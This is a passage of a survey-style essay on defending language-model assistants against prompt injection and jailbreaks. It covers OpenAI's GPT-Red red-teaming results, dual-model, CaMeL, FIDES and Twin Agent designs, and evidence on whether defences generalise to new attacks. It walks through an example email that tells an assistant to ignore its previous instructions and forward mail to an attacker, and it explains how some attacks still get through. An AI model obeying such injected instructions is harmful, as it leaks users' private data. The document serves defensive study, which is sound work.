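OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker's text is part of the chat itself. One family of attacks presents the attacker's text as the model's own earlier reasoning. Its success rate reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

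The failure rates of 4% and 0.05% come from tests in which GPT-Red, the source of the training attacks, was also the attacker. The human-written attacks from the competition all failed against GPT-5.6, but they targeted older models. For harder tests, Wallace and colleagues excluded from training the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and some whole categories of task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, though automatic grading errors may have lowered the scores somewhat.

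A model can also become harder to attack by doing less for its users. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that real attackers cannot use it. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

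## The case for systems that stay safe when the model is fooled

A few of GPT-Red's attacks still worked after OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on them. A failure rate of 0.05% means that one in every 2,000 attempts succeeds, and an attacker who automates the attempts may need only one success. If no training can make a model reliable against every input, a designer can assume that somebody will fool the model and limit the resulting harm.

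A limit of this sort is a *system-level defence*. The simplest example is withholding a permission, following the old rule of least privilege. An assistant with no way to send email cannot email private files to an attacker, however cleverly the attacker words the instructions. The defence does not depend on recognising the attack, so it works as well against unforeseen attacks as against familiar ones.

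### Managing risk without a robust model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should not start by making their models robust. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and compare an ordinary classifier with a robust one. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, and that the robust one handles attacks like any other input but is less accurate overall.

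Suppose the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust classifier is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 × 1%, or 0.95 percentage points, of accuracy. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points. The extra cost of training a robust model lowers both limits. Whether the robust classifier is worth using therefore depends heavily on how common and how damaging attacks are, and Raff and colleagues base their estimates of both partly on their own judgement.

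They also list ways to make attacks rarer or less harmful without changing what the model learns. A company can require a credit card before anyone uses its service, or have people check a random sample of the model's decisions. It can attach a digital signature to each training sample and its label, so that later tampering can be detected. It can also retrain the model often, since an attack prepared against an earlier model may fail against the current one.

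One of Raff and colleagues' case studies is a printed pattern that hides a face from a recognition system when worn on a hat. A person preparing the pictures could crop the pattern out, and anyone watching would see that the wearer was hiding something. However, they regard robust learning as one of the few workable remedies in another case study, which involves the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers extracted the text that the product treated as a sign of a harmless file and added it to malicious files. Customers run Cylance on their own computers, so an attacker can study it indefinitely.

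System-level defences work best for models whose mistakes do harm through a later action, such as a payment or an email, that other software can stop. The approach is more limited in cases like Cylance's, where a malware detector that accepts a virus has already failed at the job the customer bought it to do. Similarly, a language model that explains how to build a bomb has done the harm as soon as the user reads the answer.

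Assistants that read email and use other programs fit this description. They also weaken the claim that attacks are rare, because anyone who can send an email can attempt a prompt injection without knowing anything about the model.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Reddy and Gujral compared prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a database treats commands and data differently. Developers can therefore use *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database never runs the input as a command.

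A language model has no such separation, as Reddy and Gujral also noted. Developers can mark a stranger's email as data or train the model to give it less authority, and both make attacks harder. But the model still has no built-in separation, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

He prefers to compare it to a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore wants designers to use ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, to limit what the system can do, and to avoid language models where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

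David C's argument is a judgement about how current models work, and a new kind of model might overturn it. But anyone designing an assistant today has to use current models. He also points out that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. He fears that developers will repeat the mistake by adding language models to most applications before dealing with prompt injection.

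### An inbox with one malicious email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows what the main defences do. A user asks her assistant to summarise her recent emails about Project X and send the summary to her manager. In one email in the inbox, an attacker tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to his address.

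In an undefended assistant, ordinary software gives a language model the user's request and a list of *tools*, which are functions such as "read emails" and "send email". The model outputs a call to "read emails". The software runs that tool, adds the emails to the conversation and queries the model again. The conversation now contains both the user's instructions and the attacker's, which came in with the emails. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it outputs a call to send the top email to the attacker, and the software sends it.

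Such attacks often succeed in tests. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 tasks for an assistant to complete and 36 goals for an attacker. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) ran it on an undefended assistant that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. The assistant completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded.

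The designer could make the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything, but in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, Willison (2023) predicts that users would soon click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Even a careful user might miss stolen information that the attack encoded in invisible characters.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer. While a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's permissions. A stranger may not send email from the user's account, so the assistant could not do so either after reading the stranger's message. This stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from sending the summary the user asked for.

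### Two models

Willison's solution is to split the assistant in two. A *privileged* model can use tools but never sees text from outside. A *quarantined* model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. The inbox task would go as follows:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the emails. The controller fetches them, stores them under the name $VAR1, and tells the privileged model only the name.
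3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the emails themselves to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks to send $VAR2 to the manager. The controller inserts the summary and sends it.

The attacker's instructions reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The privileged model handles the summary without reading it. Willison allows one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller may pass the choice to the privileged model after checking that it is in the set.

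The attacker can still control what the summary contains, and could, for example, make it say that Project X is cancelled. In one of Willison's examples, the summary contains scrambled private data and a request that the reader paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

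The design also has a gap. If the user doesn't give her manager's address, the quarantined model has to extract it from her emails, and the controller stores it as $VAR3. If the attacker's email claims to come from the manager and gives a new address, $VAR3 may contain the attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the summary there without ever seeing the address.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which presents a system called CaMeL. As Willison describes it, CaMeL converts the user's request into a short program and checks the data going into and out of each step. For the inbox task, the program might look like this:

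```
emails  = read_emails("Project X")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
send_email(to = manager, body = summary)
```

CaMeL writes the program before it reads any emails, so the attacker has no influence on it. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks these records against a policy. One policy, for example, allows the assistant to create a calendar event only if the invitees are trusted. A similar policy for email would block the message to the manager if the address came from somebody else's email.

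If the user's request is genuine and the policies are right, CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add or change a step in the program, and that no tool runs on data whose origin the policy forbids. Both guarantees hold however the attack is worded, because neither depends on a model detecting it.

The guarantee does not cover what the quarantined model writes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an attacker can still alter the body of an email that such a program sends. CaMeL also does not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into her own request. If the program chooses between two branches based on an email's content, the attacker may be able to influence the choice.

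The policies can also be wrong. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines CaMeL's policy for payments, which roughly requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the details of the payment. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop. The assistant looks up the price online, where an attacker has planted a much higher figure. The policy allows the payment because Joe is the right recipient. The same policy would block a genuine request to pay a bill whose recipient appears only in an email.

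Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo. It stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of the tasks, half as many as the undefended assistant. To save computing, they let CaMeL retry a failed program three times instead of ten, and they put the completion rate with ten retries at about 35%. These numbers come from researchers who were testing a rival design. CaMeL would probably complete more tasks with a model that writes better programs.

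### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model keep choosing one step at a time instead of requiring a complete program in advance. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both systems as versions of Willison's arrangement, because both keep untrusted text away from the planning model. In FIDES, every piece of data carries two labels.

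The *integrity* label records whether the data are trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from a mixture of the two is untrusted. The *confidentiality* label records who may read the data. Suppose one update on Project X went to the user, her manager and Alice, and another went to the user, her manager and Bob. A summary of both may go only to the user and her manager, because only they could read both updates.

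FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. For a tool that sends messages, it can require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from trusted sources, while allowing the text to draw on untrusted ones. A second rule requires that every recipient be allowed to read the contents.

If the planning model read the emails directly, FIDES would treat everything the model did afterwards as untrusted and block it from sending the summary. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, as Willison's controller does, but only when showing the data to the model would lower the conversation's trust level. The model can still see trusted details, such as a system-generated date.

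The second rule can block innocent requests. In their tests, Costa and colleagues could treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. The manager did not receive the attacker's email, so under these labels the assistant cannot send her a summary that draws on it, even if the summary repeats nothing harmful. An outsider could interfere with the task just by sending an email that the assistant includes in the summary. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can enforce the first rule without the second, on the assumption that a disclosure is intentional if only trusted data led to it.

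Some tasks depend on what the emails contain, such as creating a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. For these, FIDES lets the quarantined model answer only yes or no and records in the label that the answer has this form. One bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, so the policy can let the planning model act on it. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer. If he can watch which tools the assistant uses, he can also learn something about the emails. For instance, if he sees a new event in a shared calendar, he can infer that someone asked for a meeting.

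Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. An undefended assistant suffered 152 successful attacks. FIDES suffered 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. An ordinary assistant with the same labels and policies, but without hidden variables, also stopped every attack. The difference was in how many tasks the assistants completed when nobody was attacking:

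| Setting | Undefended | Policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel. The policies allow many travel tools to run on untrusted data, so they did not reduce the simpler assistant's performance there, while GPT-4o often used FIDES's variables incorrectly. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

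The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would come from. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. In a real company, someone has to work out which fields an outsider can write to, and an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted would pass every check.

### Six patterns and what they give up

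Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose assistants can be reliably safe with current models. They suggest building assistants for narrower purposes and describe six patterns for doing so. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
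| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Changing the plan; outside text can still alter what the actions contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide up this way; a document can still get itself misclassified |
| Two models | Willison's arrangement | Simplicity; the quarantined model's text can still be false |
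| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program does not foresee; outside text can still alter what the actions contain |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into a query | Details of the request that would have helped with the answer |

Context minimisation defends against a malicious user rather than a malicious email. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to give him a large discount. If the system turns his message into a database search and then deletes the message, the instruction is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote.

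The choice depends on the task. For the inbox, an action selector would be completely safe but could not summarise anything. Map-reduce could find the emails about Project X by asking a separate model about each one, but someone would still have to summarise them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that planning first would rarely make an email assistant less useful, since incoming emails should seldom determine which actions it takes.

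### Tasks that depend on what the assistant finds

The main criticism of these designs is that many tasks cannot be planned in advance. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to collect last week's sales figures from a billing service that has moved, so the old address returns an error. A useful assistant would look up the new address, but one with a fixed plan can only try the old one again. Debugging is even harder to plan, because each test result determines what the programmer should look at next.

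A designer can add branches for problems he expects, but he cannot list every possible error. Fixed policies have the same weakness. For example, an assistant investigating a crash may discover halfway through that it needs to read a log file nobody mentioned at the start.

AgentDojo may understate how much a fixed plan limits an assistant in work such as debugging, because few of its tasks require a new plan. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to revise its plan or its policy. Costa and colleagues count differently and find that over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depend on what the assistant reads. The two counts are compatible because a prepared branch or a yes-or-no answer can handle some of these data-dependent tasks without a new plan.

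### Allowing plans to change

Xiang and colleagues would let the assistant revise its plan and policy, with another model approving each revision. A prompt injection could fool that model too, so they would show it only a structured description of the proposed change. In the billing example, the description would include the old and new addresses but not the web page that suggested the change. The system would ask the user when her wishes are unclear.

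They acknowledge that this gives up the strict guarantee. They aim to make crude attacks fail and sophisticated ones require substantial resources. An attacker might still get a harmful address approved if it looked relevant to the task, and their position paper does not measure how often this would happen.

A design based on *diffusion language models* keeps the policy fixed but lets the plan vary. Most language models write from left to right, whereas a diffusion model starts with a noisy draft and revises all of it over several rounds. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CoDA that intervenes in every round. CoDA finds the parts of the draft that matter for security, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of an email, and restricts them to values that the policy allows, but it does not restrict the rest of the text.

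If the policy for the inbox task allows only the manager as a recipient, the attacker's address cannot end up in that field. The policy doesn't prescribe any order of steps, so the assistant can adapt to what it finds. Cardei and colleagues report that no attack succeeded when the policy was correct, and that the assistant remained about as useful as before. They also tested having a language model choose the policy from the user's request, which is closer to what a real product would need, but security then depends on the model choosing well. CoDA also doesn't solve the log file problem, because a policy written at the start may forbid something that turns out to be necessary.

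Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, lets a small amount of outside information through at every step. An "explore" agent, which reads everything but cannot act, follows the work of a "safe" agent, which can act but does not see untrusted text. The explore agent sends the safe agent hints about what to do next. The hints are limited to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and a detector screens them for prompt injections.

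The researchers tested Twin Agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 232 debugging tasks in which a bug report contained malicious instructions. The undefended assistant fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97% of the attacks succeeded. When the two agents could not communicate, no attack succeeded, but they fixed no bugs either. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs and stopped all the attacks, at about twice the cost per task. On AgentDojo, it completed 62.9% of the tasks, slightly more than the undefended assistant and twice as many as CaMeL. On the Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

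Twin Agent is much more useful than the stricter designs, but it has no formal guarantee, and attacks designed against it succeeded in 11 of the 232 debugging tasks. It relies on the assumption that a short message is unlikely to fool a strong model. The malicious instruction in Costa and colleagues' example email is under 90 characters, so it would fit in a single hint. If the detector missed it, the user's mail would be safe only if the second model refused to follow it.

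## Do known and simulated attacks prepare a defence for new ones?

Patching, retraining and simulation prepare a defence for attacks that somebody has already seen or imagined. They help against a new attack only if what works against the old ones also works against it. A virus scanner or jailbreak filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, so its value against new attacks depends on how well it generalises from the ones it was trained on. A rule that stops an email assistant from sending mail doesn't need to recognise the attack, so it works even when the attack is unlike earlier ones.

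Optimists argue that studying known and simulated attacks prepares a defence for many new ones, because attackers rarely invent an attack from scratch. EchoLeak combined techniques in a new way, but security researchers already knew about prompt injection and about tricking a trusted server into fetching an address.

Sceptics reply that a model of attacks covers only what its author thought of. Biggio and Roli leave "unknown unknowns" as an open problem because a designer has to build the model from what people already know.

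Image spam is evidence for both sides. Spammers' move to images was hard to foresee, but the noise they later added was a trick already familiar from CAPTCHAs.

### Intrusion detectors and unseen attacks

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested network intrusion detectors on both altered known attacks and attacks of unfamiliar kinds. Zaro originally planned to use altered and blended versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and included some unfamiliar attacks only to check that the substitute was realistic. It turned out to be unrealistic, and this finding became the subject of the paper.

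The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic captured over five days. Each record describes one exchange between two computers, called a flow, by 82 numbers such as its duration and the sizes of its packets. After removing duplicates, Zaro had about 1.7 million flows. The attacks fell into six families large enough to test:

- denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server with traffic
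- distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does this from many computers at once
- port scans, which look for services that an attacker could reach
- brute-force password guessing
- traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers
- attacks on web applications

Zaro trained four detectors. Two of them, a random forest and XGBoost, each combine many decision trees. The other two were a small convolutional network and a small transformer. Each detector gives a flow a score, and Zaro set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would trigger it. Zaro did five runs with different random seeds, which varied the training samples and the models' starting values.

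In the first test, a simulated attacker disguised flows from families the detectors had trained on. He could change only the 42 features that depend largely on what his own computer sends, and he could change a typical feature by at most about a factor of two. Zaro tried several methods of finding a disguise and kept each detector's worst result.

The second test used a *leave-one-family-out* design. Zaro removed one family of attacks, such as port scans, from the training data, retrained each detector on harmless traffic and the other five families, and measured how many of the removed family's attacks it caught. Zaro repeated this for all six families and averaged the results to measure how well each detector caught kinds of attack it had never seen.

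| Detector | Known attacks caught | Disguised known attacks caught | Attacks from unseen families caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The third column overestimates the fourth by 24 to 72 percentage points. It is also a poor guide for choosing a detector. The tree-based detectors correctly rank above the neural networks, but the random forest and XGBoost come out equal, even though the random forest caught nearly twice as many unfamiliar attacks as XGBoost.

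The averages conceal large differences between families. Botnets and web attacks had too few flows for reliable results, but the other four show a pattern:

| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |

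Zaro thinks every detector caught DDoS because its traffic resembles DoS, which was still in the training data. But the neural networks missed nearly all DoS attacks after training on DDoS.

Detection also varied by chance. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two of the five runs and less than 26% in the other three, although the detectors differed only in which flows Zaro sampled and in other random choices. A company could not tell whether its detector was one of the good ones until the first port scan arrived.

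### How far to trust the result

A weak simulated attacker could have produced the gap by making the detectors look more robust than they were. Zaro ruled this out for the tree-based detectors with an exact search, which either finds a disguise within the limits or proves that none exists. At least 99.8% of the attack flows in this test had no working disguise. For the neural networks, a better search might find more disguises, which would narrow the gap by lowering the third column without raising the fourth.

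The disguised flows often could not occur in real traffic. In most of them, for example, a derived value such as bytes per second no longer matched the values it was calculated from. Zaro repeated the main attacks with these relations enforced, and the gap hardly changed, but nobody has shown that an attacker could send packets that produce each of these flows.

The result partly held on a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where Zaro ran three of the detectors with three seeds each. The random forest caught 83.3% of attacks from unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. All three caught over 96% of disguised known attacks. XGBoost's gap between the two kinds of attack was 28 points, less than half that on the first collection, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the data.

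This evidence comes from one single-author preprint that tested small neural networks on two benchmarks. The experiment shows that resistance to disguises is a bad estimate of resistance to new kinds of attack. But none of the detectors had adversarial training, so the experiment does not show whether training on simulated attacks would have helped with the unseen families, which is what a proactive designer would most like to know. Zaro names this as the most useful next question.

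Blended attacks provide some indirect evidence. Zaro averaged the features of flows from two different families, weighting each at between 30% and 70%. The detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these hybrids, far more than they caught from most unseen families, so the blends imitate a new family poorly. But real attackers combine techniques rather than average features such as packet size, so this result counts only against one crude version of the optimists' claim.

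### Looking for anything unusual

A defender could learn what harmless traffic looks like and raise an alarm at everything else, without having to imagine attacks. In principle, this method, called *anomaly detection*, treats old and new attacks alike.

Zaro tried two such detectors, trained only on harmless flows. An isolation forest flags flows that a few random splits separate from the rest of the data. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild harmless flows, then flags any flow it rebuilds badly. With the same 1% limit on false alarms, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of attacks per family and the autoencoder 4.6%. Both did worse than any of the four trained detectors had done on unseen families.

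The problem was that a lot of harmless traffic is unusual too. Suppose a monitor ranks 10,000 harmless flows by how unusual they are and is allowed false alarms on at most 100 of them. An attack more unusual than 95% of them still ranks below 500 harmless flows, so the monitor misses it. The monitor could catch it if allowed more false alarms, but even a 1% false alarm rate already produces 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million harmless flows a day.

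AUROC, a common measure of detectors, hides this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless flow. The isolation forest averaged an AUROC of 0.88 and the autoencoder 0.90, which look respectable beside their detection rates. XGBoost reached 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught only a tenth of them. Zaro therefore recommends reporting detection at a fixed, realistic false-alarm rate.

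Anomaly detection did help against port scans. The isolation forest caught 61% of them, more than any trained detector did when port scans were new to it. A defender might run it beside a trained detector, though their combined false alarms would have to stay within the same limit. Anomaly detection may also be more useful for choosing what people should examine than for blocking traffic. Sangfor uses it this way to group unfamiliar conversations for its security team.

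Another option is to raise an alarm whenever the detector is not confident that a flow is harmless. Zaro tested this with the two tree-based detectors, after retraining them to identify the attack family. This raised XGBoost's average on unseen families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%. Zaro did not test more elaborate methods of this kind.

### The same question for images

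Researchers found this problem in image classifiers several years earlier. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers against several kinds of disturbance at once, such as slight changes to every pixel and larger changes to a few. These classifiers withstood each disturbance less well than a classifier trained on that one alone. Tramèr and Boneh also proved, for a simple statistical model of the data, that increasing some kinds of robustness must reduce others. Adding an attack to the training list can therefore weaken a classifier's defence against the attacks already on it.

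In the same year, Kang and colleagues studied how classifiers cope with disturbances missing from their training, such as artificial fog and snow placed where they do the most harm. Defences built for small pixel changes gave little protection. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-UA, later grew to include eighteen new attacks. The researchers found that the usual robustness scores did not capture how well a classifier handled unforeseen disturbances, much as Zaro found for network traffic. Other training methods did better than the standard ones, so the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train classifiers.

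Zaro cites a related 2020 study in which Taori and colleagues compared hundreds of image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial disturbances carried over very little to natural changes in the data. No attacker chose those changes, so the finding is evidence about unfamiliar inputs in general and only indirectly about new attacks.

### Jailbreaks that work in the same way

Results are more encouraging for language models, at least when new attacks share a mechanism with old ones. The guard that Peng and colleagues retrained on one example of each jailbreak method also stopped most of the variants withheld from training, although those variants were fairly close to the originals.

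Training can carry over to more new attacks if it simulates what attacks do inside the model instead of how they are worded. Yu et al. (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, worked with the *refusal feature*, a pattern in a model's internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests. Removing this pattern has roughly the same effect as the worst possible attack on the model's safety training, so they removed it during training instead of searching for jailbreak prompts. Three popular models became much more robust against a wide range of attacks, and the method needed considerably less computation than earlier forms of adversarial training.

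Attacks that look very different to a reader may thus be similar inside the model. This similarity helps a defender only as long as new jailbreaks also work by suppressing refusal. A user who splits a dangerous question into a series of innocent ones, for instance, might get answers without having to suppress a refusal.

*Steering Beyond the Support* applies a similar approach to *safety steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity during use so that it refuses jailbreaks. Earlier versions learned from a fixed collection of jailbreaks and failed on attacks outside it. The paper's method simulates the internal state of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy. The designer still has to assume that future jailbreaks will produce states like the simulated ones, but this is a weaker assumption than relying on a list of known prompts would require.

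Jailbreakers and prompt injectors also reuse old ideas. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) examined a 2024 competition in which contestants attacked language models protected by instructions and filters. He sorted the successful attacks into four classes: requests phrased as code, text encoded as character numbers, split words, and misleading context. Spammers were already splitting words to get past filters in 2004. However, the four classes do not show that a defender could have listed them in advance, because sorting attacks afterwards is much easier than predicting them.

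### Software flaws that come back

The largest body of evidence for carry-over comes from ordinary software. Each year Google's security researchers review the zero-days that attackers have exploited against real targets, and for some years they checked how many were variants of publicly known flaws. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) put the share at 25% for 2020. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 of 18 in the first half of 2022, and *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (Google, 2023) reports 17 of 41 for all of 2022. Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days in the previous two years.

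Most of the companies involved had already issued a repair for the earlier flaw, but the repair was too narrow or had come undone. Stone describes how this happened:

- In Windows and in Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, programmers blocked the path that the known attack had taken and left the underlying flaw in place. Attackers reached it by another path.
- In Apple's iOS, programmers dealt with an overflow by checking that a size was not too large. They did not check that it was not too small.
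- In Windows, a later change undid an earlier repair.

The oldest case is a flaw in the Safari browser that programmers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. It appeared in a real attack in 2022 (Stone, 2022).

Stone's colleague Beer (2022) observes that attackers take the easiest route, and exploiting a half-repaired flaw is easier than finding a new one. Stone wants repairs thorough enough that attackers have to find a new flaw, learn an unfamiliar part of the system and develop a new method of exploiting it each time. She estimates that better patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022.

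The variant counts therefore support the optimists only by showing that many new attacks are close to old ones. Every attack on the list succeeded, so the counts are no evidence that the old attacks had prepared anyone for the new ones.

A known attack can be as dangerous as a new one when the fix has not reached users. A researcher reported a flaw in a common graphics chip to Android's security team in July 2022, and the chip's designer, ARM, released a fix in October. Google found attackers exploiting the flaw in November, but Android did not include the fix until the following April. Beer found that phones from several makers, including Google's own, also lacked fixes ARM had released for other flaws in its chips.

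### What the counts leave out

The share of 17 in 41 may overstate how common variants are, because Google can only count attacks that somebody detected, and defenders who have just studied a flaw are more likely to notice variants of it. Google lists better detection of variants as one possible reason for the rise since 2020, along with less thorough repairs and a real change in what attackers do.

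Google also revised its count of zero-days for 2022 from 41 to 62 after merging its records with those of Mandiant, a security company it had bought (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024, *We're All in this Together*). If none of the additional zero-days was a variant, the share of variants would be 27%, not 41%.

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, count 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The reviews of 2023 and 2025 do not give the number of variants, so the share of variants may have changed considerably since 2022.

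In two cases, attackers turned to other targets after a company closed off a major source of flaws. About half of the known exploitable flaws in Chrome had been use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Google introduced a protection against them, and in 2023, for the first time since its researchers began seeing zero-days in Chrome, none of the exploited ones was of this type. Attackers concentrated on the browser's JavaScript engine and on third-party components. In Windows, one component accounted for more than half of the exploited zero-days in 2019. After Microsoft tightened its security, attackers had to spread their attacks across many other components.

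By 2025, browsers accounted for less than 10% of exploited zero-days. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening browsers works, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. The share for operating systems rose to 44%. Thorough learning from past attacks thus protected the products companies applied it to, and gave attackers a reason to look for weaknesses in products where nobody had applied it.

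Google reports that attackers and honest researchers increasingly find the same flaws independently. This also favours anticipation, because it suggests that defenders and attackers think of many of the same attacks. When a company fixes a flaw that a researcher has reported, it may therefore also stop an attack that nobody has detected yet, though Google cannot measure how often this happens.

### Why closeness matters more than novelty

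These findings are compatible because new attacks vary in how closely they resemble the training data. In Zaro's test, DDoS was missing from the training data but resembled something in it, and all four detectors caught it. Password guessing was also missing but resembled little in the training data, and three of the four detectors caught almost none of it. In an earlier study by Sarhan and colleagues, which Zaro cites, detectors likewise caught most classes of attack that were missing from training but failed on certain groups whose features differed markedly from the rest.

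There is a mathematical counterpart in Maloyan's thesis. For attacks that stay close to an ordinary input, he proves that

*V*(*h*) ≤ 1 − *R*_class(*h*)

Here *h* is a model that makes a fixed decision on each input, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *R*_class is the expected probability that the decision stays the same after a small change to the input, and *V* is the model's vulnerability to attack. A model that keeps its decision with 95% probability has a vulnerability of at most 5%. For attacks that make larger changes, he has no such proof, only a formula fitted to experimental results. Certified defences have the same limit, because their proofs only cover changes up to a stated size.

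Whether a new attack is close to a known one depends on what the defence measures. Image spam is not close to any known attack if the filter examines only words. Yu et al. consider distance inside the model, where differently worded jailbreaks can have the same effect. A designer's choice of features or training methods therefore also determines which future attacks will count as close.

A defence against a known attack may not stop a similar new one. The software variants closely resembled attacks that companies had already studied, but they got through because each repair blocked only the path used the first time. A trained detector usually catches some attacks that resemble its training examples, whereas a patch may stop only the exact attack it was written for. How well a defence copes with the next attack depends on both how similar that attack is to earlier ones and how much variation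 the defence covers.

This explanation can easily become circular if researchers call an attack close because the detector caught it. Zaro's remark that DDoS resembles DoS is plausible, but it came after the result, and it does not explain why the neural networks failed when the two families changed places. To predict whether a detector will catch a new attack, researchers would need to measure the attack's distance from known ones before they run the detector.

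### A test by date of discovery

Leaving out one family approximates meeting a new attack well, but the detector still trains on the other five, including any that attackers invented later, which a real defender would not have seen. Zaro also trained on the earliest 70% of each family and tested on the rest, and the gap remained. That split ordered the flows within each family by when they occurred during the capture, but didn't account for when each family was first discovered.

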